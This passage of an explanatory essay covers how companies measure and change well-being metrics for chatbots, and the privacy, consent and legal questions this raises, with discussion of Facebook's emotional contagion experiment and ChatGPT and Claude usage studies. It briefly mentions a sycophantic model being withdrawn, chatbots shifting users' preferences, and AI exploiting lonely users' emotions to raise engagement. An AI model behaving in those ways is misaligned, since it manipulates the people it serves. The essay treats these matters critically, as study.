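| Those she ends up with | Hindsight is often wiser | Her earlier objections to being influenced no longer count |
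| Those she started with | Changing her mind seems to earn the AI nothing | The AI may reinforce a bad habit that she would have outgrown |
| Those she would have developed without the AI | This allows for ordinary change | The AI can't help her to improve on them, and harmful influence is still possible |
| All of them: the AI acts only if none of her possible selves would prefer that it did nothing | No version of her is worse off | The AI may not be allowed to do anything |

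In Bob's case, the last rule permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either accept this much caution or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

A company can best respond by asking people before launch what it should measure, and by later consulting a holdout group as well as users. Suppose 70% of both groups want the company to measure loneliness before launch. A year later, 65% of the holdout group and 40% of the users still do. The company assigned people to the groups at random, so it can attribute about 25 points of the users' 30-point fall to the chatbot.

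This comparison can detect influence but can't show whether it was bad. The users may have learned something about themselves, as students do from a good teacher. People from both groups should therefore discuss their reasons with each other. A cautious rule would be to make a new metric the target only if most people in each group accept it. If the groups disagree, the company can keep monitoring loneliness and train the chatbot on neither metric.

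The rule favours the status quo. The holdout group is also an imperfect baseline, because its members have friends who use the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to define what would have happened without an AI. The answers from before launch provide a second comparison, but they don't account for what people would have learned anyway.

### When a developer drops a metric that looks bad

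A company whose users are becoming lonelier could claim that its loneliness scale is out of date. That might be true, so outsiders need a way to judge the claim.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 problems that it had helped to create. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for the decision, one of which is that the benchmark contained flawed problems. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. These roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the full set. If models couldn't solve any of them and all the others were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%,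 so the slowdown may have been due more to flaws in the benchmark than to the models.

OpenAI also found that models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. Scores therefore partly measured what the models had seen in training.

OpenAI had an interest in the result, since the test ranked its products against competitors'. It also audited problems that its own model tended to fail, so it was more likely to find flaws that lower scores than flaws that raise them. The evidence about memorised solutions partly makes up for this, because it casts doubt on high scores, including OpenAI's. OpenAI also published examples that others could check and recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, while admitting that SWE-bench Pro had some contamination too.

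The best test of a decision to drop a metric is whether the company would have accepted the same evidence against it if the scores had been flattering. A company can make its answer more believable by committing in advance to keep publishing any metric it drops, alongside the replacement, for another year. If loneliness is still rising on the old scale, readers can see that and judge the company's explanation. An outside body should hold the results so that the company can't quietly abandon the commitment.

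### Changing too often or too slowly

If a company changes its metric every few months, nobody can tell whether users' lives are improving, but if it waits years, it may keep optimising a target that it knows is broken. The company can avoid much of this conflict by using separate metrics for optimisation and monitoring. It can change the target as soon as there is evidence that it should, and still monitor users with a life-satisfaction question whose wording stays the same for a decade.

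Removing a target can also be faster than replacing it. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic model within days, long before it could have agreed on a better reward. A company could let one senior person immediately suspend a metric's use in training, and leave the choice of a replacement to a full review. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, reviewers can always switch the system off, which protects people when no good proxy is ready.

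Sometimes the monitoring metric itself has to change. A company can then link the two series using people who answered both questions:

linked score = new score − average gap during the overlap

If the same people average 6.8 on the old question and 7.3 on the new one, the gap is 0.5, and a later score of 7.1 on the new question corresponds to 6.6 on the old one. This assumes that the gap stays the same over time and is similar for everyone. METR's correction shows that this assumption can be false. The company should check the gap separately for important groups and ask a small random sample both questions again a year later. If the gap has changed, the company should show a break in the series instead of a continuous line.

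## What is owed to the people whose data are collected?

To find out whether a metric still tracks well-being, a company has to ask people about their moods, relationships and health, often several times, and may compare their answers with what they have told a chatbot in private. The people with the most to reveal are often doing badly. A company that knows which of its users are lonely can try to help them, but it can also use that knowledge to sell them things, and someone could lose a job or a marriage if the data leaked. But if the company doesn't collect the data, its product could make people lonelier without anyone noticing.

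Collecting only a little data doesn't avoid the problem, because well-being depends on context. In Anthropic's example, a chatbot suggests a diet and an exercise routine, which is reasonable advice for most people who want to lose weight but could harm someone with a history of disordered eating. To judge the reply, the company has to know about that history. Simulated users like Transluce's let researchers study crises without exposing real people to risk, but making the simulated users realistic still required data from real chats.

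### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

The best-known dispute about such research concerns an experiment that Facebook ran for a week in January 2012. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the experiment, which tested whether people catch emotions from their friends' posts. Kramer worked at Facebook and the other two at Cornell University.

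The experiment covered 689,003 people. Software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the matching word list. The News Feed hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some of their friends' negative posts from another. Each time someone loaded the feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the person's user ID, but it stayed visible on the friend's own page. For two control groups, the feed hid a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in people's own updates.

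When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words they wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest effect was only 0.02 standard deviations, but the researchers argued that even the smallest would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook.

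It is less certain that anyone's mood changed, because the researchers didn't ask people how they felt. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* points out that psychologists had first tested the word-counting software on diaries and similar texts, not on short status updates. Someone whose friends seem gloomy may also keep her good news to herself out of tact.

The paper on Facebook's experiment said that users had given informed consent by accepting the company's Data Use Policy when they joined. Cornell's ethics board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The Common Rule, the US government's rules for research on people, did not bind Facebook as a private company. After a public outcry, the journal published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which its editor, Verma,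 defended the decision to publish the paper but was concerned that Facebook's practices might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

Informed consent usually requires that people know what a study involves and can refuse, so accepting a general policy is not enough. The policy also did not mention research until May 2012, four months after the experiment. Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, argues that experiments without consent or institutional oversight raise serious legal as well as ethical concerns. Maryland, for example, requires anyone who does research on people there to follow the federal rules, regardless of who funds it. Gleibs (2015), in *The importance of informed consent in social media research*, considers consent vital for protecting users' privacy and autonomy in large experiments.

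### The defence of experiments

Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, replies that companies constantly change their products without testing them, and that those changes affect people too. She thinks it is a mistake to be more suspicious of a company that tries two versions on random groups than of one that gives everybody an untested version, and she calls this mistake the "A/B illusion". Collins (2015), in *Please experiment on us*, quotes an article in which Meyer and Christopher Chabris apply this to Facebook's own launch, which gave people a new way to share emotional news, with unknown effects on their moods.

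Researchers disagree about how common this illusion is. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, reported that people often object to an experiment even when they would accept either of its two versions alone. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, found a problem in the statistical analysis, and correcting it removed the effect in all seven scenarios they tested. In their own research, people disliked an experiment no more than they disliked its worst version. If Dietvorst and colleagues are right, people who objected to Facebook's experiment may have objected mainly to the company hiding their friends' happy posts.

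Meyer's argument is a good answer to the complaint that Facebook assigned people at random. Meyer's chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy* (2018) adds that random assignment is normally unfair only if there is good evidence beforehand that one version is worse. In 2012, theories disagreed about whether friends' happy posts cheer people up or make them feel worse by comparison, so Facebook couldn't be sure which group would fare worse.

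A company can redesign its feed without learning who is depressed, so its freedom to change the feed doesn't give it a right to that information. Some researchers have studied emotional contagion without changing anyone's feed. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn, Kramer and colleagues, 2014) tested whether rain in one city affected the posts of friends in dry ones. *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) only observed Twitter users, because of ethical concerns about manipulating content. Both studies still raise a privacy question, because they inferred people's emotions from their posts.

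Asking for consent to every test would be impractical. According to Meyer's chapter, a user of Microsoft's search engine Bing was in about 15 experiments on any given day. A reasonable compromise is a clear general notice for ordinary product tests, and specific consent whenever a company asks about someone's mental state or infers it for research.

### What each method reveals

| Method | What the company learns | What consent it allows |
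|---|---|---|
| Opt-in survey | What people choose to report | Specific: people see each question and can skip it or stop |
| Survey linked to usage records | The same, plus when, how much and for what they use the product | Specific, if the invitation explains the link |
| Classifiers run over conversations | Signs of moods, illnesses and conflicts that people never meant to report | Often only the general terms of service, though the company could ask |
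| Sensors and emotion recognition | Guesses about feelings from faces, voices or heart rates, sometimes all day | Weak if an employer or school is asking, or if bystanders are present |

Meyer considers surveys and interviews the most benign of these methods, because people normally know they are taking part. Recordings are more troubling because they capture bystanders and create an archive that someone can search later. Chat logs have both problems. If a woman asks a chatbot about her boyfriend's slow replies, the log includes information about him, even though only she accepted the company's terms.

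People also care whether a human will read what they wrote. In 2016 the note-taking service Evernote announced that a few employees would read randomly selected notes, with names removed, to check its machine learning. Users could opt out, but many protested, and the company quickly changed the policy so that users had to opt in before employees could read their notes for this purpose.

Linking two sources of data about people can reveal more than they expect from either. OpenAI showed some ChatGPT users a survey that included the statement "I can tell ChatGPT things I don't feel comfortable sharing with other people". A user might agree with this without expecting software to classify what she tells ChatGPT and link the result to her survey answer.

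### How to analyse conversations that nobody reads

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, did this for more than 3 million conversations, in four steps:

1. OpenAI counted people's messages in ChatGPT's voice mode. Anyone among the 1,000 heaviest users on a given day joined the study group, and a random sample of voice users served as a comparison.
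2. A language model read each conversation and answered broad questions, such as whether it showed signs of loneliness or dependence. If so, the model answered narrower ones, such as whether the user preferred the chatbot to people.
3. The study kept these answers but not the text of the conversations.
4. OpenAI matched the heavy users' answers with their survey replies through an internal user identifier, which it didn't use to add any other information.

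This prevents researchers from reading people's secrets, but the fourth step requires a record of which accounts seem to belong to lonely or dependent people. OpenAI says the analysis followed its data usage policy. By contrast, the participants in its trial with the MIT Media Lab had signed up for a study that an ethics board had approved and used accounts created for it.

Anthropic (2026) went further and let outsiders design studies of Claude users without giving them any information about individuals. It worked with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR. The Oxford group studied how people feel while they use Claude. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the process:

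1. The researchers wrote a fixed set of questions for Claude to answer about each conversation. They tried them out on WildChat, a public collection of chats, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version.
2. Claude answered the questions for about 250,000 conversations per study.
3. Software grouped similar answers into clusters, and Claude wrote a short description of each. Multiple-choice answers only needed counting.
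4. The system dropped any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
5. Staff read every remaining description and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study, including some that explained how to get around Claude's safeguards.
6. The researchers received the descriptions and the counts, but no conversations.

Anthropic then tested its system by giving privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone from the results. They failed, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source program. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

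Minimum group sizes don't hide everything. If a system reports that 70 of a cluster's 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, but leaves out the count for high frustration because it is too small, readers can still infer that one conversation showed high frustration. This matters only if someone can work out whose conversation it was. The acceptable group size also depends on the subject. Anthropic points out that narrowing a cluster to twenty real people is much worse if they want to end a relationship than if they like swimming.

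The largest remaining risk is that Anthropic still holds the conversations, so a thief, a court order or a change of policy could expose far more than any cluster could. Its threat model covers what it publishes, not its own handling of user data or the security of its servers. For the study of its coding tool, Anthropic sampled only people who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models, but it mentions no such condition for the chat studies.

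Protecting privacy also reduces accuracy, because nobody can open the conversations to check Claude's answers. If a question requires Claude to find a problem in each conversation, it will report one even when there is none. Anthropic discarded one set of results from the Oxford study because it suspected that a badly worded question had made them misleading. The tool's original accuracy tests covered conversation topics, not users' emotions. In an earlier study of emotional conversations, Anthropic compared Claude's judgements with those of human raters, using only conversations that users had opted in to share, for example by submitting feedback. This respects users' choices, but those who submit feedback may not be typical.

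For well-being research, the more serious limitation is that each study draws a new random sample. This makes it harder to identify anyone by combining studies, but it also means researchers can't see whether the same person is lonelier six months later, and they need that comparison to calibrate a proxy. A company should therefore use unlinked analysis to look for problems across all its users, and follow individuals only in a smaller group who have agreed to it.

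### The law in December 2026

In the EU, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to process sensitive data, including data about physical or mental health, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or scientific research under a law with suitable safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive even if they reveal sensitive information only indirectly. A life-satisfaction score of 7 is probably not health data, but answers to a depression questionnaire are, and a label that marks someone as suicidal almost certainly is too.

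Under the GDPR, accepting general terms of service is not explicit consent, and people must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. The regulation doesn't apply to truly anonymous results, but a company that produces them from private conversations is still processing personal data and needs a legal basis.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition in terms of biometric data, such as faces, voices and ways of typing. Under the European Commission's guidelines, analysing the content of written text falls outside the ban. An employer can't use webcams to infer whether staff are happy, but the ban doesn't stop it from using a classifier to infer this from their messages, which may reveal more. The GDPR still applies to those messages,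 and European regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to monitoring by their employer.

Outside workplaces and schools, the AI Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk and requires those who use it to tell the people exposed to it. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed changes to the GDPR, including to the rules on when data without names count as personal. Because both laws have been under revision, a company should check the current official text before relying on a date or definition.

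In the United States, federal health privacy rules mainly cover healthcare providers and insurers, so state laws matter more for chatbots and feeds.

| State law | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Data that identify someone's physical or mental health, including what an algorithm infers from other data | Get consent to collect more than the requested service needs, separate consent to share it, and signed permission to sell it |
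| Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act | Voiceprints and scans of faces or hands, among others | Give written notice and get a written release first |
| Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots | Chatbots that offer, or seem to offer, therapy | Don't sell or share users' messages, with narrow exceptions, or use them to target adverts |
| California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026 | Chatbots that can sustain a humanlike relationship | Have a published procedure for suicidal users, and extra protections for known minors |

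Washington's definition is the most relevant to proxy metrics because it expressly includes "proxy" data. The state's law exempts some public-interest research that an ethics board oversees, which gives companies a reason to seek outside review. The laws leave large gaps. Utah's advertising rule, for example, does not cover a general chatbot that people happen to confide in.

### When an answer reveals a crisis

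A company that asks about suicidal thoughts has to decide beforehand what it will do if someone says yes. Nobody can follow up if the survey is anonymous, but some people will hide the truth if they can be identified. At a minimum, the company should tell people whether anyone will read their answers and how soon, and show everyone where to get help, whatever they answer.

Chatbots can respond to signs of risk immediately. Anthropic runs a classifier over active conversations on Claude.ai, and when it detects a possible risk of suicide or self-harm, a banner directs the user to a helpline or a trained professional. Suppose one conversation in a thousand involves a real risk, and a classifier flags 90% of those but also 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 correctly and 999 wrongly, so only about 8% of the flagged conversations would involve a real risk. An unnecessary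 banner does little harm, but an unnecessary visit from the police could be frightening and might discourage people from confiding in anyone. A trained person should therefore review a case before the company does anything beyond offering help.

### Payment, burden and refusal

If 80,000 people each spend five minutes on a survey, they give the company about 6,700 hours of their time. Paying them $15 an hour would cost $100,000, which a large platform can easily afford. The company should also pay people who stop halfway, so that nobody has to finish a distressing questionnaire to get the money. But very high payments can pressure people who are short of cash to reveal things they would rather keep private.

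When people decline to answer, the results can be biased in ways that are unfair to them. Someone who fears her employer or the immigration authorities has good reason not to answer, and a metric based on everyone else's answers may serve her badly. The company shouldn't infer her mood from her messages instead, because that would make her refusal meaningless.

It can offer her a safer way to answer. In randomised response, each person secretly tosses a coin before answering a question such as "Have you felt lonely most days this month?" She says yes if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails. A yes then reveals little about her, but the company can still estimate the total:

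true share = 2 × (share who say yes − 0.5)

A company can ask users whether they are lonely in a way that keeps a "yes" from revealing that any one of them is. Each user flips a coin in private, says yes on heads, and answers truthfully on tails. If 60% say yes, about 20% are lonely, because the coin accounts for about 50 of the 60 percentage points and the other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully. The company then needs six times as many answers as with a direct question to get the same precision, which is reasonable when the question is sensitive and there are many users.

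### Advertising and retention

Anthropic has warned against AI systems that exploit users' emotions to increase engagement or revenue. Well-being data would make such exploitation easier. For example, a team that knows which users are lonely at night could send them notifications then, which would probably increase return visits.

Meyer's chapter distinguishes between research that improves a product from the user's point of view and research that only increases profit. She suggests that time and engagement on Facebook are reasonably good signs of enjoyment, so research on raising them could plausibly benefit both users and the company. The evidence on chatbots is less encouraging, since people can enjoy a chatbot less while wanting to return to it more. A company should therefore promise not to use people's answers to well-being questions for advertising, pricing or retaining individual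 users, and should set a date for deleting those answers.

The promise has to cover models as well as data. If a company trains a model to predict loneliness and then deletes the surveys, it can still use the model to find lonely customers. Outside auditors should check which teams have access to the model.

### Children

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) explains that both studies excluded anyone who reported being under 18. This spared most children from having their conversations analysed, but it left little evidence about how ChatGPT affects them. Some children presumably took part anyway by giving a false age.

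Under the GDPR, an online service that relies on consent needs a parent's consent for children under 16, although countries can lower the age to 13. US federal law requires a parent's consent before a service collects personal information from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or its operator knows the user is under 13. But asking a parent can harm a teenager who has told a chatbot something she is hiding at home. For research with teenagers, a company should ask an ethics board whether parental permission is appropriate, always ask for the teenager's own agreement, and never show her answers to her parents without a serious safety reason. It can first test the riskiest situations with simulated teenagers.

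### Should communities control data about themselves?

Individual consent doesn't protect a group. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood samples to Arizona State University researchers for what they understood to be mainly a study of diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and inbreeding, among other things, and the findings could have stigmatised members of the tribe who had never given blood. In 2010 the university agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 and return the samples.

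Partly because of cases like this, many Indigenous organisations want authority over data about their peoples. The First Nations of Canada have the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession. A chatbot company could raise the same concerns by publishing that users from a small town or a particular congregation are unusually depressed. Anthropic treats such disclosures as privacy harms if the group is small and identifiable, but it doesn't count patterns in large populations, because finding them is the purpose of the research.

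A full veto for communities would let whoever speaks for a community overrule its members. The leaders of a strict religious group might block a study that could show its teenagers are miserable, even if the teenagers want to take part. It seems better to give a community a say over the questions and over any finding that names it, and to let each member decide whether to answer.
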